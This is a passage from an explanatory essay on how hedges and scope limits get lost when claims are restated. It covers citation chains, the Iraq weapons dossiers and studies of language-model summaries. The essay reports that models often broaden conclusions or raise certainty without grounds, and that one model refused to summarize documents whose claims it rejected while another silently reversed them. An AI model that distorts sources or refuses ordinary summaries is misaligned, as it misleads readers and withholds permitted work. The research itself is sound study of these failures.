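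Counting lost hedges would miss this kind of loss, because a sentence that accurately reports one of the supportive papers keeps every qualifier in its source. The missing exception ("but most patients in three other studies had no affected fibres") was in a different paper, so no single restatement dropped it.

To see how much the omission mattered, Greenberg simulated a network in which every paper supporting the belief also acknowledged the contrary evidence available at the time. He then ranked the papers with a method that search engines use to find authoritative web pages. Five of the six neglected papers now counted as authorities, alongside those that supported the belief.

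Greenberg counted 220,553 "citation paths" supporting the belief, 777 times as many as in 1996. A path is any route through the citation network. If paper C cites B and B cites A, there are three paths: C to B, B to A, and C to A through B. A single new citation to a well-connected review can therefore add thousands of paths. The number of supportive citations grew only sevenfold over the same period, to 636, which is a better guide to how often researchers repeated the claim. The paths are more useful for tracing how the claim spread. Four review articles from one research group lay on 95% of them, so many later authors may have read about the belief in a review that did not mention the contrary data.

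Greenberg classified the statements himself, and a colleague checked 17% of the papers, including all those with original data. He ran no experiments to test whether the belief was true. His evidence shows that researchers came to treat it as better supported than it was.

### Measuring certainty across many citations

A finding can also lose its scope limit when other publications cite it. In 1980 Jane Porter and Hershel Jick published a short letter reporting that addiction was rare among hospital patients treated with opioids. *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation* (Chen, Teplitskiy and Jurgens, 2025) summarises research showing that more than 600 publications had cited the letter by 2017 and that fewer than 20% of them mentioned the hospital setting. Some used the letter as evidence that opioid prescriptions in general were safe.

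Researchers picked out the letter and the beta amyloid belief because something had gone wrong with them, so large samples give a better idea of what usually happens. In *Citations and certainty*, Small, Boyack and Klavans (2019) looked for "may", "could" and "might" in sentences citing more than a million biomedical papers. To see how hedging changed over time, they took the papers with at least 20 citing sentences and set aside those cited mainly for a method. The share of citing sentences containing one of the three words fell from 9.5% in the year a paper came out to 6.9% twenty years later. For papers published in 2000, it fell from 12.3% to 7.8% over 17 years.

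Latour and Woolgar would predict this decline, but it may be justified. If later studies confirm a finding, authors should hedge it less, and this is roughly how Small and colleagues interpret the decline. They did not compare the citing sentences with the wording of the original papers, so their figures cannot show whether hedging fell because the evidence grew stronger or because caveats were lost. Some of the hedges they counted also concern something other than the cited paper's finding. One example is a paper on using small RNA molecules to classify cancers, which authors cited in sentences about whether certain tumour cells might resist radiotherapy. Hedging around that paper rose from 5% four years after publication to 15% after ten, so authors sometimes put hedges back.

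Chen and colleagues matched 13 million citing sentences with the closest finding in the cited paper and had a model score how well the two agreed, from 1 to 5. They then compared about 50,000 pairs of papers that cited the same claim. In each pair, one paper cited only the original, while the other also cited an intermediary that had cited the original. The papers that also cited an intermediary scored 0.06 lower on average, and their scores tended to be lower when the intermediary's own score was low.

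A difference of 0.06 on a scale that spans four points is tiny. The comparison may understate the effect of relying on an intermediary, since many of the researchers who cited both papers had presumably read the original. The score also measures much more than certainty, and a pair can score well even when the citing sentence makes a stronger claim than the source. One pair that Chen and colleagues present as a good match scored 4.15. The source reported that playing music and talking to a fetus "is associated with" fewer autistic-like behaviours, and the citing sentence said this "might prevent" them. The Cardiff coders would have counted that as a stronger causal claim.

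Puy, Linga and colleagues (2025), in *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*, applied Greenberg's approach to the claims that irrigation produces 40% of the world's crops and uses 70% of the fresh water people withdraw. Across 3,693 documents, they found that in 9% of citation paths an uncertain claim became a definite one. For example, one document gave the crop figure as 40%, citing a source that gave 40–45%. In about 8% of paths, later authors added uncertainty that their source had not expressed, so there was hardly any overall drift towards certainty.

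Even so, the certainty was unfounded. Only about 1.5% of the documents cited for the two numbers contained original data, and Puy and colleagues calculate that the true shares could range from 18% to 50% for crops and from 45% to 90% for water. Most of that uncertainty was missing from the literature from the start, because early authors stated the numbers without showing where they came from.

Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies that checked a total of about 32,000 citations by hand. They estimate that 16.9% of citations misreport their source and 8.0% do so seriously. These errors include plain slips, such as "42 patients" for a source that described 42 abscesses in 40 patients, so the share caused by lost qualifiers must be smaller unless the checkers let many dropped hedges pass. Chen and colleagues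 describe a more directly relevant study, in which about 19% of 3,347 citations in leading psychology journals left out an important nuance or misrepresented the source altogether.

The neglect of contrary papers also seems to have been unusually severe in Greenberg's case. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes similar neglect in the literature on removing cancer that has spread to the lungs, where a network analysis found only two citations to an article that questioned the operation. But in research on bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, *Selective citation in scientific literature* found that papers reporting harm were only 1.5 times as likely to be cited as papers that didn't.

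### The American estimate and its public version

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies completed a classified National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons, the most authoritative kind of joint assessment they produce. The CIA issued a public white paper on the same subject that month. After the 2003 invasion failed to turn up the weapons, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence compared the two documents in its *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004). The first two rows below show changes in wording described in a press account reproduced by Global Policy Forum.

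| Classified estimate | Public white paper | What readers lost |
|---|---|---|
| "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production" of four chemical agents | "Baghdad has begun renewed production" | The sign that this was a judgement |
| "we have little specific information" on Iraq's chemical stockpile | Omitted | A warning about thin evidence |
| A dissent about the purpose of Iraq's drones | Omitted | The fact that experts disagreed |
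| Another dissent, with the agencies named | Dissent kept, names omitted | Who disagreed |

Readers who see "we assess" can tell that analysts drew a conclusion from incomplete evidence. The committee concluded that cutting such phrases had turned many assessments into statements of fact. Omitting the names of the dissenting agencies also mattered because, according to the committee, they were widely regarded as the leading experts on the points in dispute. Readers have much less reason for doubt when told that "some analysts disagree" than when told that the best-qualified analysts do.

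Some uncertainty had already disappeared in the estimate, before the white paper. The committee found that the estimate's main judgements went beyond the underlying intelligence or lacked support in it. Kerr (2004) notes in *Iraq Intelligence Failures* that the estimate contained many caveats but still failed to explain to policymakers how uncertain its judgements were. One of those judgements was simply that "Baghdad has chemical weapons", so even an exact copy would have misled the public. The estimate did include the admission of "little specific information", which disappeared only from the public version.

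### The British dossier

The British government had published its own dossier in September 2002, based on assessments by the Joint Intelligence Committee, a group of senior officials who assess raw intelligence for ministers and departments. Salon (2004) reported that these assessments regularly carried caveats about reliability and gaps in the evidence. The later Iraq Inquiry confirmed that the committee had consistently described the intelligence on most of Iraq's chemical, biological and nuclear activity as limited.

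The Butler Review, which reported in July 2004, found that the dossier did not make these warnings clear enough. It called this a "serious weakness", in a passage quoted by Disarmament Diplomacy, and said readers may have believed the intelligence was "fuller and firmer" than it was.

The review also traced how the caveats were lost. On 9 September the committee had completed an assessment for military and other planners, who need to know about the worst case. If Iraq might use chemical weapons, for example, troops need protective suits even if an attack is unlikely. According to the review, the dossier repeated the assessment's precautionary judgements in a shortened version that merged separate points and left out the caveats. The public had no way of knowing that the judgements came from a document meant to help soldiers prepare for the worst.

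The best-known claim in the dossier was that Iraq could deploy some of its chemical and biological weapons within 45 minutes of an order. Before publication, weapons specialists in the Defence Intelligence Staff objected to the wording and asked for "intelligence suggests" instead of "we judge", but their superiors did not act on the objection. "We judge" was the overconfident wording in the British case, even though deleting it in the American case made claims sound like facts. How much doubt such a phrase conveys depends on the alternatives a reader has in mind.

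News reports of the review then dropped one of its qualifiers. RFE/RL, a broadcaster funded by the US Congress, reported that Butler had concluded the dossier should not have included the 45-minute claim. The review actually concluded that the claim should not have appeared without an explanation of what it was believed to refer to. The dossier had repeated an omission already present in the classified assessment.

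### Shortening or advocacy

A writer may drop a caveat from a summary to save space or to make the summary more persuasive. The British review's remark about a shortened form points to the first reason. But deleting "we assess that" is hard to justify as a way to save space, since it removes only three words.

Additions are better evidence than omissions, because shortening cannot produce them. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*, the Senate committee found that the American white paper contained threatening language that was absent from the classified estimate. The white paper is also hard to regard as a mere summary of the estimate, because Prados, in *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*, describes a draft from July 2002, before Congress had asked for the estimate. Some of the missing caveats may therefore never have been in the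 white paper's text.

The British government also wanted its dossier to support the case for tougher action against Iraq. An earlier inquiry by Lord Hutton considered whether wording suggested by the prime minister's press staff had affected John Scarlett, who chaired the Joint Intelligence Committee. Hutton thought Scarlett might have been "subconsciously influenced", according to a British Academy lecture on the two inquiries.

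Advocates can drop caveats without lying, since people already convinced of a claim may sincerely think its caveats are unnecessary. Butler told reporters there had been "no deliberate attempt" by the government to mislead, according to The Independent, and PBS (2004) quoted him as saying there was no evidence that ministers disbelieved what they told the public.

Motives are harder to judge in the beta amyloid case, where the claim spread without the evidence against it. Greenberg argues that repeating an accepted claim helps researchers publish and win grants, and he found biased citation or unsupported facts in eight of the nine funded applications he obtained. But two of the six neglected papers came from the same laboratory as the four widely cited ones, and its members rarely mentioned those two either. They may have been protecting a theory or, in Greenberg's other explanation, they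 may have had little more to say about a negative result.

Neither intelligence case shows how often officials drop caveats. The inquiries took place because the war was controversial and the weapons were not found. If troops had found large stockpiles, the same deletions would probably have attracted little attention. A fair estimate would need a sample of public documents chosen without regard to whether their claims proved true, each checked against its classified source.

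Scarlett told the Iraq Inquiry that since the Butler Review, the front page of every British assessment has carried a box setting out the strengths and weaknesses of the intelligence (quoted in the Inquiry's chapter *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002*). The main judgements can stay short, and anyone who copies them has the caveats on the same page.

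## Summaries and rewrites by language models

Press officers and intelligence officials had deadlines and employers and drew on other documents, so it is hard to tell why a particular caveat disappeared. Language models are easier to study because a researcher can give a model one text and one request, collect thousands of restatements and compare each with its source. The main studies have looked at changes in how widely a claim applies and how certain it sounds.

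### Broader conclusions

Peters and Chin-Yee collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, 4,300 of abstracts from leading journals such as *Nature* and *The Lancet* and 600 of full medical articles. Four of the models were in wide use at the start of 2024: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA 2 70B and Claude 2. The other six, tested in March 2025, were ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4.5, LLaMA 3.3 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek.

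Coders recorded whether each abstract, article and summary had a broad conclusion, meaning at least one generic statement, present-tense result or piece of advice. One abstract reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" of one kind of extra heartbeat. A ChatGPT summary changed this to "does not significantly increase", which counts as broader because it no longer describes only the people in the study.

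The models received one of three requests. The first was a plain request for a summary. The second included an instruction to "take a deep breath" and work step by step, a phrase that had improved accuracy in earlier research. The third included an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies. The table shows how many texts had a broad conclusion when the models summarized 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which already had one.

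| Model | Plain request | Step by step | No inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – | – |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | – | – |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| Claude 2 | 19 | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – | – |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |

The study's best-known result is that DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases. These percentages are the counts in the table minus the 20 abstracts that were already broad. They understate how often the worst models overgeneralized, because a model can only broaden a narrow conclusion, and only 80 of the abstracts had one. With the plain request, LLaMA 3.3 broadened 71 of those 80, or 89%, and narrowed only two of the other 20.

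Claude models stayed closest to the abstracts. Peters and Chin-Yee found no significant difference between the abstracts and the summaries by any of the three Claude models, and recommended Claude for summarizing science. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced twice as many broad conclusions as the abstracts, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that it preserved their scope.

Newer models tended to do worse than older ones in the same family. With the plain request, the count rose from 34 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 50 for GPT-4 Turbo and 65 for ChatGPT-4o, then fell to 41 for ChatGPT-4.5. It rose from 51 to 89 between the two LLaMA versions and from 19 to 40 across the three Claude versions. Ten models are too few to establish a lasting trend, and companies have since replaced all of them.

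Peters and Chin-Yee compared models' summaries of 100 articles with summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, which reports new medical research to specialists. The experts' summaries were not detectably broader than the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' (interval 3.06 to 7.70).

The models in that average differed widely. The study's regression coefficients correspond to odds ratios of about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo (accessed through its API), 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek. The difference for GPT-4 Turbo isn't significant at the study's corrected threshold. The study also compared the models with experts writing for other experts, which is a demanding standard. University press releases often go beyond the paper, so they might have been closer to the models' summaries.

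As with the press releases, the odds ratio makes the gap look larger than the percentages do. If 20% of human summaries had a broad conclusion, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 55% of the models' summaries did, or 2.7 times as many. News coverage also broadened the comparison. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reported that versions of ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek were five times more likely than human experts to oversimplify findings "in an analysis of 4,900 summaries". Only 600 of those summaries had human counterparts, and none of these came from Llama.

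### Whether a broader conclusion is an error

A summary has to leave things out, and a generic statement such as "smoking causes cancer" can be a good way to report a well-supported finding, even without a sample size. If the evidence justifies a broad conclusion, a model that states it may be more useful to a patient than one that recites the details of the trial.

Peters and Chin-Yee accept much of this and agree that readers often want to know what a result means for them now. But they reply that someone who asks for a summary of a text should get that text's claims. Peters told Live Science that generalization can seem "benign, or even helpful, until you realize it's changed the ...".

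Brevity does not explain most of what they counted, either. Changing "was associated" to "is associated" saves no words, and the experts at *NEJM Journal Watch* condensed the same articles without making their conclusions detectably broader. Some of the models' conclusions also added claims that the source's conclusion lacked. One trial concluded that weekly doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 left out the 26 weeks, which saved space, but it also added a claim about safety, calling the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them.

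Other cases are much milder. One abstract described its results as "supporting the use of the Mediterranean diet" in patients who already had heart disease, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that the diet "should be considered" for them. Few doctors would act differently because of this change from description to advice, but it counts as much as the dulaglutide case in the percentages.

Peters and Bertazzoli tested how wording affects readers' interpretation of research conclusions. They asked 432 people to each rate how widely 18 conclusions applied, on a five-point scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people". Each conclusion appeared as a generic, in the past tense or with a hedge ("might" or "the study suggests"), and different people saw different versions. Ratings averaged 0.36 points lower for the past tense than for the generic, and 0.30 points lower for the hedged version. These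 averages also include 100 sets of ratings from two chatbots, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

Changing "lowered" to "lowers" therefore affects more than style, although the effect, a third of a point, is not large. The past tense reduced psychologists' ratings by about half a point more than laypeople's, and Peters and Bertazzoli cite an earlier study in which laypeople saw no difference in scope between the past tense and generics. So a patient may miss a limit that a researcher expressed through the past tense, even if a model preserves it. For such readers, an explicit phrase like "in the 300 adults studied" is probably safer.

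The same study asked people to choose the best of four wordings for reporting a statistically significant finding with a medium-sized effect. Most (64%) chose "this study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", and only 6% chose the generic, "XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the generic 52% of the time, while DeepSeek-V3.1 mostly agreed with the people. ChatGPT-5 is newer than any model in the summary test, so this is some evidence that the preference for generics persisted after the models of early 2025. But choosing among four sentences is a different task from summarizing a paper, and a model might do better when it has the source text.

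### How often certainty changes

A claim can keep its scope and still lose its "may". Belem and colleagues measured this separately. If c is how certain a text sounds, from 0 to 1, then for each pair of texts

δ = c(rewrite) − c(original)

and, over a whole set of pairs,

certainty distortion = number of pairs where δ is not 0 ÷ number of pairs

δ is positive when the rewrite sounds more certain than the original and negative when it sounds less certain. If a model raised certainty in 30 of 100 rewrites and lowered it in 15, certainty distortion would be 45% and the ratio of increases to decreases would be 2. The measure ignores the size of each change, so replacing "may" with "can" counts as much as replacing it with "does".

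The value of c cannot be read directly from a text. Belem and colleagues tried scoring each text separately, but adding a word like "strongly" barely changed the scores. They therefore had the model GPT-5.4 mini compare the two texts directly. They labelled the texts only "Text A" and "Text B", and had the model explain what made each sound certain or uncertain and choose one of five answers ranging from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B". The model compared each pair in both orders. If both answers favoured the same text but by different amounts, the milder one counted.

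This judge matched the human consensus somewhat better than the average individual did. In a preliminary test with simpler answers, it recognised 99 of 100 pairs in which the researchers had deliberately lowered the certainty and 91 of 100 in which they had raised it. It was less reliable on 100 pairs meant to be equally certain, where it called the new version more certain in nine cases and less certain in four. Some of those pairs may really have differed slightly, but the judge could report a distortion rate of around 13% even when nothing important has changed.

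The source texts were 397 single-sentence findings from research papers and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, half of them chosen because they expressed doubt. Five models paraphrased every sentence. They also rewrote the research findings as a *New York Times* journalist might and simplified the X-ray sentences for patients. The table gives the percentage of rewrites that were more or less certain than the original.

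| Model | Research: paraphrase | Research: news style | X-ray: paraphrase | X-ray: simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

News style produced the most changes. One paper said its studies "provide evidence" that growth factors can make an amputation wound regenerate. Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced this phrase with "Scientists have discovered", and Gemini's and Qwen's versions also said researchers had discovered it. GPT-5.4 nano, which made such changes less often, kept "provide evidence".

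Most of these changes were slight. When Belem and colleagues counted only the pairs that the judge called clearly different, the rates for news style fell from 44–75% to 4.3–15.6%. An older automatic scorer, trained on human ratings of certainty, also gave lower rates of 29–42% for news style and 3–6% for simplified X-ray sentences. These results suggest that models often change the certainty of a sentence slightly, and change it clearly in perhaps one news rewrite in ten.

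The same judge found a change in 23.9% of the news sentences that human journalists had written about these findings, about half the rate of the best model. The comparison is loose because the journalists had whole papers and interviews to work from, and nobody asked them to restate one sentence.

Shortening explains some of the increase in certainty, since shorter rewrites were more likely to sound more certain. But Belem and colleagues also separately examined rewrites within one word of the original's length. For several models, about half of the news-style rewrites in this group still sounded more certain than their sources.

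### Which way certainty moves

Most models raised certainty more often than they lowered it, usually 1.5 to 2 times as often. For instance, where a sentence said that happiness at having a child "may be strongest" the first time, Gemini wrote that it "is strongest". GPT-5.4 nano raised certainty 3 times as often as it lowered it on X-ray sentences, but did both about equally often on research findings.

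Part of this pattern is unavoidable, because sentences that are already very tentative or very firm can hardly become more so. To allow for this, Belem and colleagues compared the most and least certain quarters of the sources. All the models except GPT-5.4 nano raised certainty in 50% to 75% of the most tentative research findings, while the models lowered it in only 20% to 50% of the firmest. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini even made the wording of about a fifth of the firmest findings stronger. In one paraphrase, "we show" became "our analysis proves".

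Llama 3.3 was the clearest exception, lowering certainty in about 20% of X-ray sentences and raising it in about 12%. The older scorer gives the opposite result for the same model, with certainty rising in 11.8% of X-ray paraphrases and falling in 1.2%. The judge that produced the first result agrees better with people, but the finding is not reliable because it reverses when the scorer changes.

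The problem persisted in larger models. Belem and colleagues ran the two tasks below on larger versions of three model families between March and May 2026. The figures for lower certainty are the total minus the increases.

| Model | News style: more certain | News style: less certain | X-ray paraphrase: more certain | X-ray paraphrase: less certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 23.2% | 21.1% | 20.8% | 5.0% |
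| GPT-5.4 mini | 15.1% | 24.4% | 9.8% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 31.0% | 16.2% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.6% | 25.2% | 19.9% | 9.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1% | 26.7% | 11.4% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% | 24.0% | 17.4% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 48.6% | 26.7% | 14.8% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% | 19.6% | 15.5% | 3.1% |

The full GPT-5.4 changed certainty in about as many news rewrites as the smallest version, but it lowered certainty twice as often as it raised it. Claude raised certainty less often with each step up in size, from about half of news rewrites to less than a third. Gemini's rate hardly changed with size. On X-ray sentences, Claude Sonnet 4.6 lowered certainty more often than it raised it, although the next smaller and larger Claude versions did the reverse. The claim that language models make statements sound more certain is therefore true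 of most of these models on most tasks, but without qualification it leaves out these exceptions. The test did not include models released in the second half of 2026, and these results give little basis for predicting how those models would do.

People usually ask a model to rewrite or summarize a text longer than one sentence. Belem and colleagues also had the models paraphrase 500 abstracts from 2020 and summarize each in one sentence. Depending on the model, certainty changed in 15% to 25% of the claims that the judge could find in both versions, well below the rates for single sentences. Increases in certainty outnumbered decreases by between 3 and 11 to one, a much greater imbalance than for single sentences. For complete findings sections of X-ray reports, certainty changed in only 2% to 5% of sentences. People checked the judge's work on single sentences but not on whole documents,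 so the exact rates for documents are less reliable. The comparison also leaves out any claim missing from the summary, along with its hedges.

### When models add doubt

The tests so far used ordinary findings that were unlikely to conflict with what a model had learned. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested claims that do conflict. They wrote 940 pairs of short documents that each presented a claim as the conclusion of a large study. The documents in a pair were identical except that one made a claim the models accept and the other made a claim that contradicts it. The models summarized each document, and a summary passed if it reported the claim at full strength, with or without a separate disclaimer.

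When asked simply to summarize, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed on about 99% of the claims it accepts and 66.7% of those it rejects. This was the largest gap among the 22 model versions in the study, and the smallest was 3.8 points. Some failed summaries changed "confirmed" to "claims" or "alleges", and others added words such as "debunked". On safety and social topics, Claude's typical failure was refusing to write a summary, which it did in 46.6% of cases. On the same topics, one version of Tulu 3, an open model, reported the opposite of the source in 46.9% of cases without indicating that it had done so.

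A chatbot that refuses to repeat a document's false health claim gives a wrong answer to someone who asks what the document says, perhaps in order to refute it, though other readers may be glad of the refusal. Adding doubt changes a claim's certainty, just as deleting a "may" does. Models seem to add this doubt only to claims they have firm grounds to reject. When Belem and colleagues checked ordinary research findings, a model's agreement with a claim did not predict whether the model raised or lowered the claim's certainty.

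The 99% and the two-thirds of news rewrites in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed the certainty come from different tasks, with different thresholds for counting a change. Zahraei and colleagues asked for summaries of firmly worded documents, which have few hedges to lose, and their categories describe obvious interventions by the model. Belem and colleagues asked for rewrites in a journalist's style, often of tentative sentences, and counted any detectable shift in certainty. A model can therefore do well on a test of faithful summaries and still mishandle hedges.

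### Temperature

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks a less likely one. At temperature 0 it always picks the most probable word (greedy decoding), so it gives nearly the same output each time it is run on the same prompt.

The two main studies lead to opposite advice about temperature. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend temperature 0 because the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7. Belem and colleagues found that greedy decoding increased certainty distortion by 9% to 20% compared with temperature 1, mostly by making rewrites sound more certain.

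Both results can be right, because the studies measured different things. "The drug may lower the risk of stroke" is a hedged claim in the present tense, so it counts as broad in one study and keeps its hedge in the other. "The drug lowered the risk of stroke" is narrower in scope but sounds more certain. If a low temperature leads a model to write more sentences like the second, the scope measure improves and the certainty measure gets worse. The studies also used different models, comparison temperatures and tasks, any of which could explain the disagreement. Testing the same rewrites for both scope and certainty would settle it.

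Some indirect evidence weighs against relying on a low temperature to convey certainty accurately. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models simulated forecasts and had them choose a phrase for each, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". At lower temperatures the models answered the same forecast much more consistently, but their phrases matched the actual probabilities slightly less well. Many people could not follow either recommendation, since chat interfaces often have no temperature setting.

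### Asking for accuracy

In the first table above, six models received both the plain request and the request to avoid inaccuracies, and five of them produced broad conclusions more often with the latter. Across all the summaries of abstracts, asking for no inaccuracies raised the odds of a broad conclusion by a factor of 1.9 (interval 1.11 to 3.26). In Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, Peters warned that people may expect such a request to produce a more reliable summary, and said the findings suggest "the exact opposite".

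That is too strong as general advice. Asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet for accuracy reduced its broad conclusions from 31 to 24. More than half of the net increase in the table comes from DeepSeek, which went from 46 to 87. It also rose to 68 when it was only told to work step by step, so the mention of inaccuracies may not be the whole cause. Perhaps more elaborate requests produce longer summaries, which have more sentences that could contain the single generic needed to count as broad. The study also tried only one wording of the accuracy request, and "do not introduce any inaccuracies" doesn't specify that a change of tense is an inaccuracy.

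Belem and colleagues added instructions to preserve the meaning, then not to make things up, and then to preserve the degree of certainty. With all three, the average rate of certainty distortion fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases of research findings and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news style.

The two general instructions reduced increases and decreases in certainty by similar proportions, so the rewrites still leaned towards more certainty. Only the instruction about certainty brought the two roughly into balance. This helps someone who reads hundreds of summaries and wants an unbiased overall impression. It is much less useful to someone relying on a single summary, such as a doctor reading one patient's report, because about 40% of the rewrites still differed from their source in certainty.

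The studies thus disagree less than they first appear to. An instruction that names the property to preserve seems to help with that property, while a general request for accuracy has helped in some tests and hurt in others. These experiments have not yet shown that an instruction such as "keep the past tense and name the people studied" would help preserve scope as the certainty instruction helped preserve hedges. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest a similar approach, in which developers could have their software request the past tense for every summary of a study.

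### Conversational and formal hedges

Research papers and X-ray reports use a fairly small set of formal hedges. People use others when they speak, such as "kind of" and "I wonder", and summarizing can affect the two kinds differently. In *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection*, Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa (2026) studied transcripts of 74 long Japanese YouTube videos about health. They used a small open model, Qwen2 7B, to summarize each transcript. They then counted formal hedges, such as the Japanese for "it is considered that" and "not necessarily", and conversational ones, such as the Japanese for "maybe" and "I feel that".

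Conversational hedges fell from roughly five per hundred words to fewer than one. Formal hedges rose to about 0.5 per hundred words, which made up for only a small part of the loss. Someone who counted hedges with a list drawn from academic writing could therefore conclude that the summaries were more cautious than the speakers.

Words that express certainty also became rarer in the summaries, as did words about emotions, time and other people, so the summaries were not simply more assertive. The model seems to have turned hesitant speech into explanatory prose, where both "maybe" and "definitely" are out of place. Some of the lost hedges were probably filler, since a speaker who says "kind of" in every sentence is not expressing doubt each time. One formal hedge in a summary may also replace several conversational ones. Counting words cannot distinguish these cases from the loss of a real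 warning.

Wake and colleagues tested whether shortening the transcripts made false medical claims harder to detect. They gave a larger Japanese model each video's title and description with either the full transcript or the summary, and asked whether the video was genuine or misleading. The model missed one of the 64 misleading videos with full transcripts and 32 with summaries. It also recognised four of the ten genuine videos with full transcripts and eight with summaries, so the summaries made both kinds of video look more trustworthy. Lost hedges may have contributed, but the experiment cannot isolate their effect because many other features of the text changed too. In addition, one researcher labelled all the videos alone, and only ten were genuine.

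Copying selected sentences word for word had no detectable effect on the rate of either kind of hedge, and the model then missed nine misleading videos instead of 32. But when Wake and colleagues checked eight of the videos by hand, they found that this method had left out 77% of the sentences about medicine or health. Copying preserves a hedge inside a sentence that the model selects, but it can still omit a caveat that is in a separate sentence.

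## Why qualifiers are dropped and claims are kept

Press officers, scientists, officials and language models all drop qualifiers, but they differ in memory, incentives and training, so no single cause is likely to explain all of these losses. Researchers have tested some proposed causes much better than others.

### Saving space

Restatements are usually shorter than their sources, and a writer can cut a qualifier without losing the topic. If length were the main reason qualifiers are dropped, the shortest formats would have the fewest qualifiers, and restatements as long as their sources would keep nearly all of them.

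Psychology journals fit the first prediction. In *How scientists communicate*, DeJesus (2020) summarises a 2019 study of 1,149 articles by DeJesus and colleagues. Generics made up 16% of codable sentences in abstracts but 40% in research highlights, an even shorter summary that many journals now require. Highlights are also meant to attract readers, so the difference may not come from length alone. The *NEJM Journal Watch* summaries also show that people can shorten a text and keep its scope.

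Belem and colleagues used a regression to predict whether a language model's rewrite would sound more certain than its source, based on the change in length, the similarity in meaning, the model and the task. News-style rewriting still increased certainty after controlling for length, so shortening could not be the whole explanation.

Several models also made about half of their news-style rewrites sound more certain, even though the length barely changed. A model may have cut a hedge such as "may" and added an adjective elsewhere, but that saved no space. Models therefore often make claims sound more certain without any pressure to be brief.

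### The conventions of a genre

Research papers conventionally hedge their conclusions, while news stories tend to open with a discovery. Someone who turns a paper into a news story may therefore make its conclusions sound more certain just by writing the way journalists do.

Belem and colleagues collected paraphrases and news-style rewrites of the same sentences, which makes it possible to test the effect of the requested style. Compared with paraphrasing, news style raised the share of rewrites with altered certainty by 27 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, but by only 5 to 7 points for Llama 3.3 and GPT-5.4 nano. Since the source sentences were identical, the requested style must have caused most of the difference.

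It is less clear that the models learned this from real journalism, because journalists changed the certainty of the same findings about half as often as the best model did. Convention also can't easily explain the plain paraphrases. Hedging is normal in academic prose, so a model following academic conventions should have kept the hedges, but all five models changed certainty in more than a third of their paraphrases.

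X-ray reports fit the explanation better. Radiologists have established phrases for degrees of doubt. Models changed the certainty of X-ray sentences less often than that of research findings, even though the X-ray sources contained about three times as many hedges and similar markers per hundred words.

Conventions can also remove words that express confidence, which may be why "definitely", like "maybe", became rarer in the summaries of Japanese health videos.

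### Rewards for sounding sure

A press officer wants coverage, a scientist wants citations and grants, and a government may want support for a war. All of them have a reason to drop qualifiers if readers respond better to bold claims.

Readers seem to prefer generic claims to qualified ones, but only slightly. In three experiments with 1,578 people, DeJesus and colleagues found that readers judged findings more important when the summary used a generic rather than more specific wording, such as "some people" or "under certain circumstances". Peters and Bertazzoli asked people and two chatbots how likely they were to read more about a finding, share it or use it. On a five-point scale, the past tense lowered these ratings by only 0.05 points compared with a generic, and a hedge lowered them by 0.07. The past tense made findings slightly more credible, though hedges made them less so.

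The research on press releases also found little sign that caveats reduce coverage, so the actual reward for dropping a qualifier may be small. Incentives could still matter if writers expect a larger reward than they get. Incentives also best explain the threatening language that officials added to the American white paper on Iraq.

Training may lead language models to drop qualifiers. After a model has learned to continue text, developers usually train it further on people's preferences. In one common method, people choose between pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If people tend to choose decisive answers, this training will discourage hedging.

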